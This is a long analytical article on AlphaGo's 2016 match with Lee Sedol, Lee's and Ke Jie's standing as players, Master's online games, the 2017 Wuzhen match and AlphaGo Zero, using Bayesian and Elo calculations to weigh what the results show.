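The search could also be too optimistic about the positions after move 79, because it scores a move by the average of its simulations. If White has one winning line and many losing ones, and only 5% of the simulations have followed the winning one, the average for Black is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, close to a certain win, although Black is lost against correct play. The search corrects this as it shifts simulations toward the winning line, but that takes time, and AlphaGo's formula for dividing its clock scheduled the longest searches about seventy moves later. Ormerod thought the mistake was of this general type, which he considered a known weakness of Monte Carlo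 tree search. DeepMind had no explanation that day, and Hassabis said the team would look into it back in London.

Between moves 87 and 101, AlphaGo played a series of moves that only lost points. Mile Gu, a physicist at Nanyang Technological University quoted by 9to5Google, attributed them to the program's goal of maximizing its chance of winning. When every sensible move probably loses, the move with the highest estimated chance of winning can be a trick that works only if the opponent misses the one correct reply. Such tricks had almost no chance against Lee, and each one made AlphaGo's position worse. A human in that position would more likely have kept the game complicated and waited for a real mistake. AlphaGo resigned at move 180, when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%.

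Whether the wedge should have worked is less clear. On the day of the game, apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, suspected that if AlphaGo had replied one point to the side, White could have done no better than a ko, and would probably have lost it because Black had plenty of threats nearby. If he was right, Lee's move was a very hard problem that AlphaGo failed to solve, and AlphaGo's position before the move was as good as it had estimated.

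Lee called the win "invaluable" and said he would not trade it for anything in the world. He also said he had found weaknesses in the program (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*).

### Game five

The rules called for a random choice of colors in the last game, but Lee asked for Black, and Hassabis agreed. AlphaGo seemed to be stronger with White, and Lee had already beaten it when it had Black, so a win against its better color would be worth more to him.

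In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries on all five games, written by Fan Hui with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, both 9 dan (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries*, 2016). They include AlphaGo's estimates during play, so the commentary on the last game, *Game 5* (Fan, 2016), can be compared with what people were saying at the time.

Professionals thought AlphaGo made a serious mistake between moves 48 and 58, when it lost a group of stones in a corner. Michael Redmond, a 9 dan who was commentating in English, thought it had missed a standard capturing sequence that human players learn as a pattern, and estimated that this lost it about five points. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had seemed to make "quite a big mistake". But AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 56% at move 26 to above 70% by move 68, because the dead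 stones had helped it seal Lee in elsewhere.

Lee then invaded AlphaGo's framework. On move 79 he turned back to make his group safe instead of pushing out into the center. Fan thinks Lee would have pushed out in perhaps nine games out of ten, but that his gains in the corner had made him feel he was ahead and could play safely. Fan guesses that Lee regretted this move more than any other in the match. In AlphaGo's later analysis, pushing out was the better move and would have left the outcome uncertain.

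After that the estimate rose steadily, to 76% at move 80, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144. Commentators thought the game was close until the end, and it was close in points. Lee was about 2.5 points behind when he resigned at move 280, with both players in overtime and only half-point moves left. One would expect a small, safe lead from a program that does not try to increase its margin. But the percentages are AlphaGo's own estimates, and in game four it had estimated about 70% just as it made the losing move, so we can't tell from them how close Lee came to winning.

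### What 4–1 shows

AlphaGo won four of the five games, the same proportion as its eight wins out of ten against Fan Hui in October. The Elo formula therefore gives the same gap, 241 points, this time over a player rated about 600 points higher than Fan, though five games are too few to measure a gap well. Google wrote that the score surprised everyone, including DeepMind.

One way to see this is to start with no opinion. Let p be AlphaGo's chance of winning a game against Lee, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the match. Four wins and one loss then make each value likely in proportion to p⁴(1 − p). Scaled so that the total is 1, the density is 30p⁴(1 − p), and the chance that p is more than one half is

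∫ 30p⁴(1 − p) dp from ½ to 1 = 1 − (6/32 − 5/64) = 57/64

or about 89%. So there is roughly one chance in nine that Lee was the stronger player and lost anyway. The 95% range for p runs from 0.36 to 0.96, which is a gap anywhere from about −100 to +540 Elo points. On the same assumptions, AlphaGo would have won a sixth game 5/7 of the time, or 71%.

The last column of the table applies this calculation to the score after each game.

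| Game | Date | AlphaGo's color | Moves | Winner | Chance that AlphaGo was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | White | 186 | AlphaGo | 75% |
| 2 | 10 March | Black | 211 | AlphaGo | 88% |
| 3 | 12 March | White | 176 | AlphaGo | 94% |
| 4 | 13 March | Black | 180 | Lee | 81% |
| 5 | 15 March | White | 280 | AlphaGo | 89% |

If Lee had also won the fifth game, the figure would have dropped to 66%. Fan writes that the last game seemed more important than who had won the match, and by this calculation it mattered a good deal.

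Someone who had a firm opinion before the match should reach a different estimate. The results favor "AlphaGo was stronger" over "Lee was stronger" by 57 to 7, or about eight to one. A person who had given AlphaGo a 10% chance of being the stronger side, as many Go players would have, should raise that to about 48% after the match. The estimate is still this low after a 4–1 result because there were only five games. The way the games were played is further evidence, and professionals who had dismissed the October program were generally much more impressed by this one.

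The match is far better evidence that AlphaGo had improved. If AlphaGo had still been at its October rating of 3140, it would have had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of winning four or more games against Lee.

DeepMind's later ratings put AlphaGo Lee at 3739, which is 224 points above Lee's 3515. This is close to the 241 points, but partly because the ratings include the results of this match. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, they were included because ratings from self-play alone would have been unrealistically high. At roughly 300 points a stone, the three-stone figure would put AlphaGo Lee about 525 points above Lee Sedol, who would then have had only about a one in five chance of winning at least one of the five games. His win in game four is evidence against a gap that large, but doesn't rule it out.

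The 5–0 win over Fan Hui was the clearer result, since the same calculation gives a 98% chance that AlphaGo was stronger than its opponent. The 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is more important because Lee was a stronger player than Fan.

### Could Lee have done it again?

An average over five games is misleading if Lee had found a way to beat AlphaGo by the fourth, and there were reasons to think he had. People who played the older programs repeatedly had often learned to beat them, and Franz-Josef Dickhut's comebacks in 2014 and 2015 fitted that pattern. The Korean commentator Song Taegon, a 9 dan, thought after game four that Lee could now read AlphaGo better. Fan writes that a second win might have meant that Lee had worked out how to beat the program, and that the match score would then no longer have reflected their relative strength.

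AlphaGo's single loss doesn't need a special explanation. If AlphaGo was 241 Elo points stronger, Lee had a 20% chance of winning each game and a 67% chance of winning at least one of the five. But the way AlphaGo lost game four makes it look like more than bad luck. The program took eight moves to detect that its position had collapsed, and then played moves that a good amateur would have avoided. This was a real weakness in the search, and nothing suggests it was gone two days later, since the program was the same.

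Lee could exploit this weakness only in a position containing a strong move that the policy network had almost ruled out and that the first few simulations would misjudge. He couldn't create such a position at will. In the fifth game he tried a similar plan, taking territory first and then invading, but AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances never collapsed.

By asking for Black in the fifth game, Lee also gave up the most direct test, which was to repeat his moves from game four as White and see how far AlphaGo followed. It might not have followed for long, because a search spread over many machines doesn't always give the same result twice, but two of their games had already begun with the same 11 moves. The fifth game instead tested his general strategy with Black.

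Lee's loss in the fifth game is only weak evidence that his win in the fourth was a one-off. If he had learned enough by the fourth game to win half the time from then on, he would still have had a 50% chance of losing the fifth, compared with 80% if he had learned nothing. The loss was therefore only 1.6 times as likely if the win was a one-off. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before the last game should have raised the probability of a one-off to only about 62%. Settling the question would have taken perhaps ten or twenty more games against the same version, which DeepMind never offered to Lee or anyone else.

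### Whose defeat it was

After losing the third game, and with it the match, Lee told the press conference that it was "Lee Sedol's defeat" and not a defeat of mankind. He also said that he had misjudged AlphaGo's abilities and felt powerless.

After the fifth game he still held to the first half of this. He apologized for losing but said, "I don't feel that AlphaGo is necessarily better than me", according to the British Go Association. Janjevic (2016), in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*, quotes him as saying that the program was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" and that people still had a good chance. Some of this may have been pride, but a one-in-nine chance that he was the better player is not negligible, and he had just lost by 2.5 points in a game he thought he could have won.

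The Korean association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9 dan before the last game. That same day, Go Ratings listed the program as the fourth-best player in the world, one place above Lee. The ranking was cautious, since the 4–1 score by itself would give AlphaGo a rating of about 3756, higher than any human on the site.

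## Whether Lee Sedol was the best player in the world in March 2016

By March 2016 Lee Sedol was probably no longer the strongest player in the world. Ke Jie, an 18-year-old from China, had a higher rating and three recent world titles, and had won eight of his ten games against Lee. The last of those wins came on 5 March, four days before AlphaGo's first game in Seoul. Of the four meanings of "best" (rating, titles, chances in a particular match, career), only career gives Lee a strong claim. He had won 18 international titles, more than anyone except Lee Changho, who has a rival claim.

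### Lee's career

Lee was born in 1983 on Bigeumdo, an island in the southwest of South Korea, and turned professional at 12. He was 3 dan at the start of 2003. That March he won the LG Cup by beating Lee Changho, and the Korean association promoted him straight to 6 dan. He became 7 dan in May after reaching a domestic final. Winning the Fujitsu Cup in July made him 9 dan, 101 days after he had become 6 dan.

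These are his international titles:

| Tournament | Years Lee won it |
|---|---|
| Fujitsu Cup | 2002, 2003, 2005 |
| LG Cup | 2003, 2008 |
| Samsung Cup | 2004, 2007, 2008, 2012 |
| World Oza | 2004, 2006 |
| BC Card Cup | 2010, 2011 |
| Chunlan Cup | 2011 |
| Asian TV Cup | 2007, 2008, 2014, 2015 |

Without the Asian TV Cup, a tournament of fast games, Lee's title count is 14, the figure forum members used when he played Gu Li in 2014. The most recent of the 14 was the 2012 Samsung Cup. Lee then lost two major finals in 2013 and another in January 2016.

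His yearly results also suggest that his best years were over. He won 74 games and lost 14 in 2010, but won 53 and lost 27 in 2015, when Ke won 75 and lost 18. In February 2013 Lee had announced that he would retire within three years and move to the United States to promote Go, but he was still playing when the AlphaGo match began a month after that deadline. He retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

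Lee Changho won 21 international titles, so Lee Sedol did not have the most titles even by the broad count. Lee Sedol has a better claim to the greatest career than to the most titles. A member of *The Reign of Ke Jie* argued that until Lee Changho's play declined, only Lee Sedol and perhaps Gu Li had any claim to be as strong as him. Most people would probably still put Lee Changho first, because he dominated for longer.

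### His place on the rating lists

*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post on the computer-science blog Gödel's Lost Letter, listed Lee as fourth on Go Ratings on 11 March, when AlphaGo led 2–0. Ke Jie was first, Park Junghwan second and Iyama Yuta third. By 14 March the list included AlphaGo in fourth place, which moved Lee down to fifth. AlphaGo rose to second, behind Ke, after the last game. Some accounts therefore say that Lee was fourth and others that he was fifth.

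| Date | List | Lee's place |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bae Taeil's world ranking | 8th |
| End of September 2014 | Bae Taeil's world ranking | 5th |
| January 2016 | Go Ratings | 5th |
| 11 March 2016 | Go Ratings | 4th |
| 14 March 2016 | Go Ratings, with AlphaGo 4th | 5th |
| 15 March 2016 | Go Ratings, with AlphaGo 2nd | 5th |
| January 2018 | Go Ratings | 5th |

The first two rows use the formula that Bae devised for the Korean association's ranking. Lee's eighth place comes from *World ranking by Dr Bae Taeil*, where a poster objected that Iyama, with one international title, ranked three places above Lee, who had 14. On Go Ratings in March 2016, Lee was not the top Korean, since Park was ahead of him.

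According to emeraldemon in *Park Junghwan is The Best*, a forum thread from early 2018, Lee Sedol was number one until about September 2011, when Park overtook him. Ke overtook Park in about August 2014. These dates come from later calculations, so new results can still move them by a few weeks or more.

Iyama's third place is the weakest part of the list, since he played few games against foreigners. He beat other Japanese professionals about as often as Park or Lee would have been expected to, so he got a similar rating. That rating is accurate only if his dominance in Japan would have carried over to games against Chinese and Korean players. *World ranking (April) by Dr. Bae Taeil* (trout, 2016) linked in April 2016 to a new list from Bae that had Iyama 17th and no other Japanese player in the top 100.

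Members of that thread disagreed about which list was more accurate. One thought Iyama's results in his few games against foreigners were good enough for the top ten, and that his rating suffered because he gained little from beating weak opponents and lost a lot when they beat him. Another thought that beating weak opponents had inflated his rating. Iyama had also lost four of his six games against Lee, though six games are much weaker evidence than the hundreds each had played against other people. Ke had lost his only game against Fu Chong, and nobody concluded that Fu was stronger. If Iyama was rated too high, Lee was third in March 2016. Ranking Lee first would also mean discounting the ratings of Park and Ke, who both played regularly against the strongest Chinese and Korean professionals.

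### Eight games to two

Ke turned professional in 2008, at age ten. He won his first world title, the Bailing Cup, in January 2015 as a 4 dan, and rose to 9 dan that year. In September he reached the top of the official Chinese list. When he won the Samsung Cup in December, he became the first player since Lee in 2011 to win two major international titles in one year, according to Shine's *Go champ primed for battle with computer*. In January 2016 he won the MLily Cup, his third such title in twelve months.

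Ke Jie beat Lee three games to two in the MLily final. Ke beat him again on 11 February in the final of the HeSui Cup, and on 5 March in the last game of the Nongshim Cup, a team event between China, Japan and South Korea. Lynn gives the score between them at that point as eight wins to Ke and two to Lee. Since Lee won two games in the MLily final, he must have lost all five of their other games.

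The MLily final was very close. Its last game was decided by a half-point ko, an endgame fight over a single stone. Some Korean 9 dans said Lee lost because of the Chinese scoring rules. Others called this misleading, because Chinese komi also differs and the two differences cancel out.

Both arguments can be right, depending on who makes the last move. Korean rules, unlike Chinese ones, count only surrounded empty points and captured stones, so the last small move of a game can be worth a point under Chinese rules and nothing under Korean rules. Komi is also a point higher under Chinese rules. If Black makes the last move, Black has played one more stone than White and gains a point under Chinese counting, but the larger komi cancels it, so the result is the same under both sets of rules. If White makes the last move, both have played the same number of stones, and the larger komi gives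 White an extra point. A game that White wins by half a point under Chinese rules would then be a half-point win for Black under Korean rules. Winning the last ko is one way to get the last move, which is probably why the commentators brought up the rules. Still, both players knew the rules in advance and would have played the ending differently under others.

If Lee had won that game, he would have taken his first major title since 2012 and trailed Ke 3–7 instead of 2–8. He would still have been behind Ke on Go Ratings.

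The head-to-head score probably exaggerates Ke's advantage. 세상의모든계산기 (2016), a Korean website, reposted a note from late March listing Ke at 3615 points on Go Ratings. Lee had 3515 when DeepMind announced the match. A 100-point gap gives Ke a 64% chance of winning a game, whereas an 8–2 score by itself would suggest 80%. A 64% favorite still wins at least eight games out of ten about 24% of the time, so the score doesn't contradict the ratings.

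Their later games fit the smaller gap better. Ke led Lee 13–5 by the end of Lee's career. If both counts cover the same games, Ke won only five of the eight they played after March 2016, or 63%. One of Lee's three wins came in autumn 2016, in a Samsung Cup semifinal that he lost 2–1.

### "World champion"

Go has no equivalent of the chess world title, which the holder defends against a challenger. It has several international tournaments, most of them founded since the late 1980s by sponsors in different countries, and no body ranks one above the others. The Samsung and LG Cups are Korean, and the Chunlan, Bailing and MLily Cups are Chinese. Some take place every year and others every two years or more, and a few, such as the Japanese Fujitsu Cup, no longer exist. Go players call the winner of any major international tournament a world champion. Shine uses the phrase this way when it reports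 that Ke "became the new world champion" by winning the Bailing Cup as a 4 dan.

In this sense there can be several world champions at once, and a player who has stopped winning can still be called one, as a former Wimbledon winner can in tennis. Lee had been a world champion 14 times, but he held none of the major titles in March 2016. Ke held three, so he would have been the choice for a single reigning champion.

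Journalists mostly didn't make these distinctions. In January 2016 Scientific American called Lee "world champion Lee Sedol" under its headline and "one of the game's greatest players" in the article. AFP, in *Google's AlphaGo gets 'divine' Go ranking* (2016), mentioned his 18 titles and placed him among the greatest players of the modern era, which is accurate. In January 2017, after AlphaGo had won some online games against Ke, Fortune (2017) called Ke the "reigning world Go champion". There was no such title for Lee to lose to Ke, though a reader who followed both stories might have concluded that he had lost one.

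DeepMind and Google were more careful. Google introduced Lee before the match as "the top Go player of the past decade", and afterwards called him "the best Go player of the last decade". Whether this is true depends on how one judges the best player of a decade. Lee won eight major titles between 2006 and 2012, and Lynn independently calls him the most decorated and dominant professional of the period. But someone else was number one for the last four and a half years of the decade before the match. A reader who doesn't know this is likely to take the phrase to mean that Lee was still the best in 2016.

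In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo was the first program to defeat "a world champion". The word "a" makes this correct, but most readers outside Go would take the phrase to mean the reigning champion, as it would in chess. The paper's main text is clearer, and describes Lee as the winner of 18 international titles.

### Why DeepMind chose Lee

In their public descriptions of Lee, Google and DeepMind cited only his record over ten years as evidence of his strength. They called him a "legendary" player and the match AlphaGo's "ultimate challenge", but did not mention his ranking at the time.

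DeepMind almost certainly knew the ranking. When it submitted its paper in November 2015, it took Fan Hui's rating from Coulom's site, where Ke was at or near the top. But a company choosing an opponent that autumn had good reasons to prefer Lee. Until 9 December Ke had won only one major title, and he had led the official Chinese list for only a few months. Lee had been famous since 2003. Ten years of results are also harder to dismiss than a few good months, and AlphaGo's win would have meant less if Ke's rating had fallen soon afterwards. (It didn't. Ke stayed at number one until late 2017.)

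There is no evidence that DeepMind chose Lee because he was past his best and would be easier to beat. Most professionals expected him to win, and DeepMind could have found an easier opponent among the hundreds of professionals, including 9 dans, between Fan Hui and Lee. Choosing Lee instead of Ke made the match easier by about 100 rating points, out of roughly 700 between Fan and Ke.

### How much the choice mattered

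The table compares the two gaps, using Lee's rating of 3515, Ke's of 3615 and the 2908 that DeepMind used for Fan. Lee's rating is from January and Ke's is from late March, so the gap between them could be off by 20 or 30 points. When AlphaGo was fourth on the list with 3533, Lee was just below it, so Ke was at least about 80 points ahead of Lee.

| | Ke against Lee | Lee against Fan |
|---|---|---|
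| Rating gap | 100 | 607 |
| Stronger player wins one game | 64% | 97% |
| Expected score over five games | 3.2–1.8 | 4.85–0.15 |
| Stronger player wins a best-of-five match | 75% | 99.98% |
| Gap in stones, at 300 points a stone | one third | two |

Lee could expect to beat Ke, the top-ranked player, in one match out of four, while Fan could expect to beat Lee in about one out of 4,000. The gap between Lee and Ke is real, but a bad week can hide it, and the ratings are not accurate enough to make much of it.

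The gap still changes what AlphaGo's 4–1 score proved. Starting from no opinion, that score makes it 89% likely that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, meaning that its chance p of beating him in a game was above one half. To be stronger than Ke, AlphaGo had to beat Lee more often than Ke would, so p had to be above 0.64. The same calculation gives

∫ 30p⁴(1 − p) dp from 0.64 to 1 = 1 − (6 × 0.64⁵ − 5 × 0.64⁶) = 0.70

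So the program that beat Lee was probably also stronger than Ke (about a 70% chance), but this is far from proven.

The gap in strength between Fan and Lee was much wider than the one between Lee and Ke. For the October program to be stronger than Lee, its chance of beating Fan had to be above 97%. Given its eight wins and two losses, and again starting from no opinion, the probability of that is 0.35%. People who said in January that the Fan match showed little about how AlphaGo compared with Lee were right about the program that had played it, but those who said in March that the Lee match showed nothing about how it compared with Ke were exaggerating.

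These figures are valid only if a player who is stronger on average is also stronger against AlphaGo, and Lee may have been an exception. The 4–1 score gives AlphaGo a rating of about 3756, against which the ratings would have given Ke a 31% chance in each game and Lee 20%. But before the match, players had said that Lee's gift for unexpected moves was most likely to trouble AlphaGo, and he won the fourth game with such a move. No other human played a match against that version. If "best" refers to a single match, Lee may have been as good a choice as Ke, but one game is too little evidence to say more.

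### Ke Jie's claims

Ke said several times that he would do better than Lee against AlphaGo. Before the match, he claimed that "AlphaGo can't beat me", Shine reported. After Lee had lost two games, Ke gave himself a 60–70% chance against the program, according to Lynn.

This was too high according to the ratings. The table uses the 100-point gap to show how likely it was after each game in Seoul that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke.

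| After game | Score (AlphaGo–Lee) | AlphaGo stronger than Ke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0 | 59% |
| 2 | 2–0 | 74% |
| 3 | 3–0 | 83% |
| 4 | 3–1 | 59% |
| 5 | 4–1 | 70% |

When Ke put his chances at 60–70%, the evidence favored AlphaGo by almost three to one. He had a better argument than the ratings suggest, though. He had won eight of his ten games against Lee, and AlphaGo went on to win four of its five, so anyone judging only by results against Lee would have rated them equal. If Ke was an 80% favorite against Lee, it was 51% likely after the second game that he was stronger than AlphaGo, and 66% likely after the fifth. But Ke's results against everyone else did not support that large an advantage over Lee, and neither did his later games with Lee.

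After the match Ke was less sure, but he told Shine that he still believed he could beat AlphaGo, because machines "have loopholes in certain calculations". He also said that the program kept improving, that his chances would shrink over time and that nobody could easily predict the result of a later match. The program's improvement was a more sensible worry than the rating gap, because he and Lee were about a third of a stone apart and AlphaGo had gained much more than that between October and March.

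DeepMind wanted to play Ke Jie too. Hassabis said he was interested in Ke as the next opponent. When AlphaGo first appeared on Go Ratings, in fourth place, DeepMind research scientist Raia Hadsell wrote on Facebook, "Up for a match, Ke Jie?"

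## AlphaGo against the top-ranked player, 2016 to 2017

Ke Jie played his match against AlphaGo in May 2017, fourteen months after Lee Sedol's match in Seoul. In the meantime AlphaGo passed him on the rating list without playing a game, and then beat him three times online under another name.

### First place without playing

During the Seoul match, Ke said he did not want to play AlphaGo because he thought it was weaker than he was and might copy his style, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo AI to take on the reigning Go world champion* (2016). After the match, AlphaGo ranked second on Go Ratings, behind Ke. It moved into first on 18 July 2016, as China Daily's *AlphaGo now world's No 1 Go player* (2016) reported the next day. It played no public games between 15 March and 29 December that year.

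The change came from other people's games, because whole-history rating revises past estimates as new results come in. Most of the site's evidence about AlphaGo was its five games against Lee Sedol. If Lee did better than expected in the spring, the method would also raise its estimate of his strength in March. AlphaGo would then have scored 4–1 against a stronger opponent than the site had assumed, so its rating would rise, as player B's does in Coulom's example of the two newcomers.

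China Daily mentioned only this link to Lee's score, but losses by Ke would also have closed the gap. AlphaGo's curve stayed level after its last game because the method doesn't assume a rise or a fall when there are no results. Its first place in July was therefore based on the same five games as its second place in March, but the estimates for the players ranked near it had changed.

The method also assumes that a player's strength changes at a human pace. Over the 289 days between the end of the Seoul match and AlphaGo's next public game, the typical change under this assumption would be about 64 points (the square root of 14 × 289). DeepMind later put AlphaGo's gain over that period at 1,119 points. Even a third of that would be about six times the typical change. Coulom took AlphaGo and another program, DeepZenGo, off the list in January 2017, and argued that each new version of a program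 should count as a different player. Ke's first place on Go Ratings in May 2017 was therefore among humans only.

### Sixty wins as Master

On 29 December 2016 an account called Magister began beating professionals on the Go server Tygem. It changed its name to Master the next day and moved to another server, FoxGo, on 1 January. It played about ten games a day and hardly rested, so many players suspected it was a program. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first human to beat it. After its 59th win, people in the server's chatroom learned that Aja Huang was operating the account, and on 4 January Hassabis confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. Master finished with 60 wins and no losses.

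AlphaGo's opponents included the three players who had ranked above Lee Sedol in March 2016. Ke lost three games, Park Junghwan five and Iyama Yuta one. Shin Jinseo, then a 16-year-old 6 dan, also lost one. Lee did not play. Of the 60 games, 33 were against 9 dan professionals. Twice the operator entered a different move from the one AlphaGo had chosen, and AlphaGo won those games too.

As the table shows, these games are much stronger evidence of AlphaGo's lead than the Seoul match was. The last column gives the smallest lead, in Elo points, compatible with the score at the 95% confidence level. With a smaller lead, AlphaGo would have done that well less than 5% of the time. For a clean sweep of n games, the lowest plausible chance of winning each game is 0.05^(1/n), or 95.1% for 60 games.

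| Games | Score | Smallest plausible lead |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol | 4–1 | −113 |
| Master against Ke, online | 3–0 | −94 |
| Master against Ke and Park, online | 8–0 | 137 |
| Master against everyone, online | 60–0 | 516 |
| Master against Ke, online and at Wuzhen | 6–0 | 76 |

The 516 points are Master's lead over its average opponent, who was weaker than Ke. If we guess that the average opponent was 150 points weaker than Ke, Master was at least about 370 points ahead of him. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee had still left a 30% chance that Ke was stronger than AlphaGo.

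The variety of opponents matters as much as the number of wins. In Seoul, AlphaGo played only one person, and a professional with a different style might have troubled it more. By 4 January it had played most of the strongest professionals in China and South Korea, and none had beaten it.

The obvious weakness of these results, as the European Go Federation pointed out at the time, was that all the games were fast. Most players had three overtime periods of 20 or 30 seconds and at most one extra minute, though Master allowed the veteran Nie Weiping 60 seconds a move because of his age. Professionals make more mistakes at that speed. Programs also search less, but that probably weakened Master only a little, since a network of the same design later played at professional level by DeepMind's ratings without any search. Some opponents may also have treated an anonymous online game as an experiment,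 though Ke had learned privately beforehand that Master was AlphaGo.

In January Ke said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", less than a year after calling AlphaGo weaker than himself.

### Three games at Wuzhen

The official match, at Wuzhen in China, answered the objection about speed. Ke had been the top-ranked human on Go Ratings for about two and a half years. He was also first on the Chinese association's list, the Korean world ranking and a Japanese list of world ratings. He had beaten Lee in eight of their ten games before Seoul, so DeepMind could not fairly be accused of picking a champion past his best.

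AlphaGo won all three games, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. Ke began the first with a move at a 3-3 point, close to the corner. DeepMind's *AlphaGo’s next move* describes this as a move that few people played but AlphaGo favored. He lost by half a point after 289 moves. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis wrote that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's estimate, but Ke resigned after 155 moves. In the third game, Ke gained an advantage in the center, and AlphaGo switched to building a framework at the top. Ke resigned after 209 moves with about 32 minutes left on his clock, while AlphaGo had about an hour and a half. He called it "one of the greatest matches that I've had", the American Go Association reported. A team of five professionals also lost to AlphaGo at the event.

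An equal opponent would win all three games at Wuzhen about one time in eight, so those wins alone are weak evidence. But Ke had now lost all six of his games against AlphaGo. Starting from no opinion, as in the calculation for the Lee match, six straight wins give a probability of 127/128, or about 99%, that AlphaGo was stronger than he was. The online games had already made this very probable. At Wuzhen, long thinking time, preparation and a known opponent did not help the best human enough to win a game.

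After that, nobody of note seems to have disputed it. Ke called AlphaGo "the God of Go", according to Fortune (2017), and Shi Yue compared its play to "games from far in the future". Before the Seoul match, Shi had thought AlphaGo played at a professional level but some way below the top. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition at the end of the event.

### Why half a point was not close

The first game at Wuzhen looks as close as a game of Go can be. If every point on the board belonged to a player, Ke had 184 points as Black and AlphaGo had 177 as White, and the 7.5-point komi raised AlphaGo's total to 184.5. If Ke had taken a single point from AlphaGo, he would have won by 1.5.

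But AlphaGo plays to maximize its chance of winning rather than its margin, as it did against Fan Hui, so its lead tends to shrink as its victory becomes more certain. Late in a game, when it can read every remaining move to the end, it rates a line that wins by half a point as highly as one that wins by ten.

We can check this against the online games. Fourteen of them went to a final count, and AlphaGo won eight of those by 2.5 points or less. Including the first game at Wuzhen, AlphaGo won all nine of the narrow games. If each had been a toss-up, the chance of that would be about one in 512. Between two people, a half-point margin usually means the game was in doubt, which is why so many spectators misread AlphaGo's half-point win at Wuzhen.

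### AlphaGo Zero

According to Okun, Master ran on a single machine and used a tenth of the computation of AlphaGo Lee, so a bigger computer cannot explain its improvement over AlphaGo Lee. In Wuzhen, David Silver said that DeepMind had trained Master entirely on games that earlier versions played against themselves, which was slightly inaccurate. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, Master first learned to imitate human games and then improved by self-play.

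AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October, had no human games at all. It began with random moves and the rules. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the search no longer played games out to the end with a fast policy. Training repeated this cycle:

1. In each position, the program searches with 1,600 simulations, guided by the network's move probabilities p and its estimate v of the result. The share of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
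2. The program picks its move using π and plays on until the game ends with result z, which is +1 or −1.
3. Training changes the network's weights θ to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The first term of the loss trains v to predict the result, the second moves p toward the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search spends 60% of its visits on it. Training raises the 5% toward 60%, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can look further. The search is always somewhat stronger than the network that guides it, so the network can keep improving without a teacher.

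After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger by DeepMind's ratings than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that exact version 100–0, with the same two hours per player as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs and AlphaGo Lee used 48. A version of AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat Master 89–11 with the same time limits. Nature received the paper in April 2017, before Ke lost to Master in Wuzhen, so DeepMind probably already had a program stronger than Master by then.

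The 100–0 score shows that AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than a program that had lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol. The score is only indirect evidence of how AlphaGo Zero would do against people, because DeepMind published no games between it and a professional.

### Ratings from games within the family

These are DeepMind's 2017 ratings. The fourth column applies the Elo formula to each gap.

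| Version | Rating | Lead over the version above | Implied chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 595 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 1,119 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5185 | 327 | 87% |

AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, which simply plays its most probable move, had a rating of 3055.

At the end of 2016 Ke's rating on Go Ratings was 3634. Taken literally, DeepMind's figures put Master 1,224 points ahead of him, so he would win about one game in 1,150. *Truth From Zero?*, a December 2017 post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter, also takes the ratings literally. It measures AlphaGo Zero's achievement partly by its lead of more than 1,500 points over the best human players, and compares this with a lead of less than 700 in chess for AlphaZero, a later program that learns several games.

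The ratings cannot be read that precisely, because they have very little connection to games against people. DeepMind calculated them from a tournament among its own programs at five seconds a move. It kept AlphaGo Fan at its earlier rating, which depended on Fan Hui's, and added the results of the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches to counter self-play bias. The published description does not include Master's 60 online games or its match with Ke. The top two ratings therefore rest on games between versions of AlphaGo and are linked to people only through the two older versions.

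Games between versions of the same program can exaggerate a gap in strength because the versions tend to share weaknesses. A new version learns from positions that earlier versions reached, including many where they went wrong, so it can become very good at punishing mistakes that professionals don't make. Suppose each new version beats the last 75% of the time, a gap of 191 Elo points, but half of that gain comes from exploiting those mistakes. After five new versions, the rating would rise by 954 points, but the gain against people would be about 477.

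Leela Zero's ratings had risen about five times faster than its strength against ELF, and they stayed inflated. Uberdude's figures in chut's thread show Leela Zero gaining another 392 points on its own scale between 30 July and 25 August 2018. Over the same weeks, ELF's share of wins against it fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, a real gain of about 90 points for Leela Zero.

AlphaGo's final ratings were probably less inflated. DeepMind compared finished programs in one tournament instead of adding up gains from hundreds of small promotions, so luck did not accumulate in the same way. Master's record against people is also evidence against inflation as bad as Leela Zero's. If only a fifth of its 1,119-point gain had been real, Master would have been about 330 points ahead of Ke and, on the earlier guess, 480 ahead of its average online opponent. Its chance of winning 60 games in a row would then have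 been only about 1 in 40.

The same record can't confirm the higher figure, though, because a player 800 points ahead of every opponent would still win 60 straight games 55% of the time, compared with 94% for a player 1,200 points ahead. Master's lead over Ke was probably between 370 and 1,224 points, and even games against professionals were no longer an efficient way to narrow that range.

### Three stones

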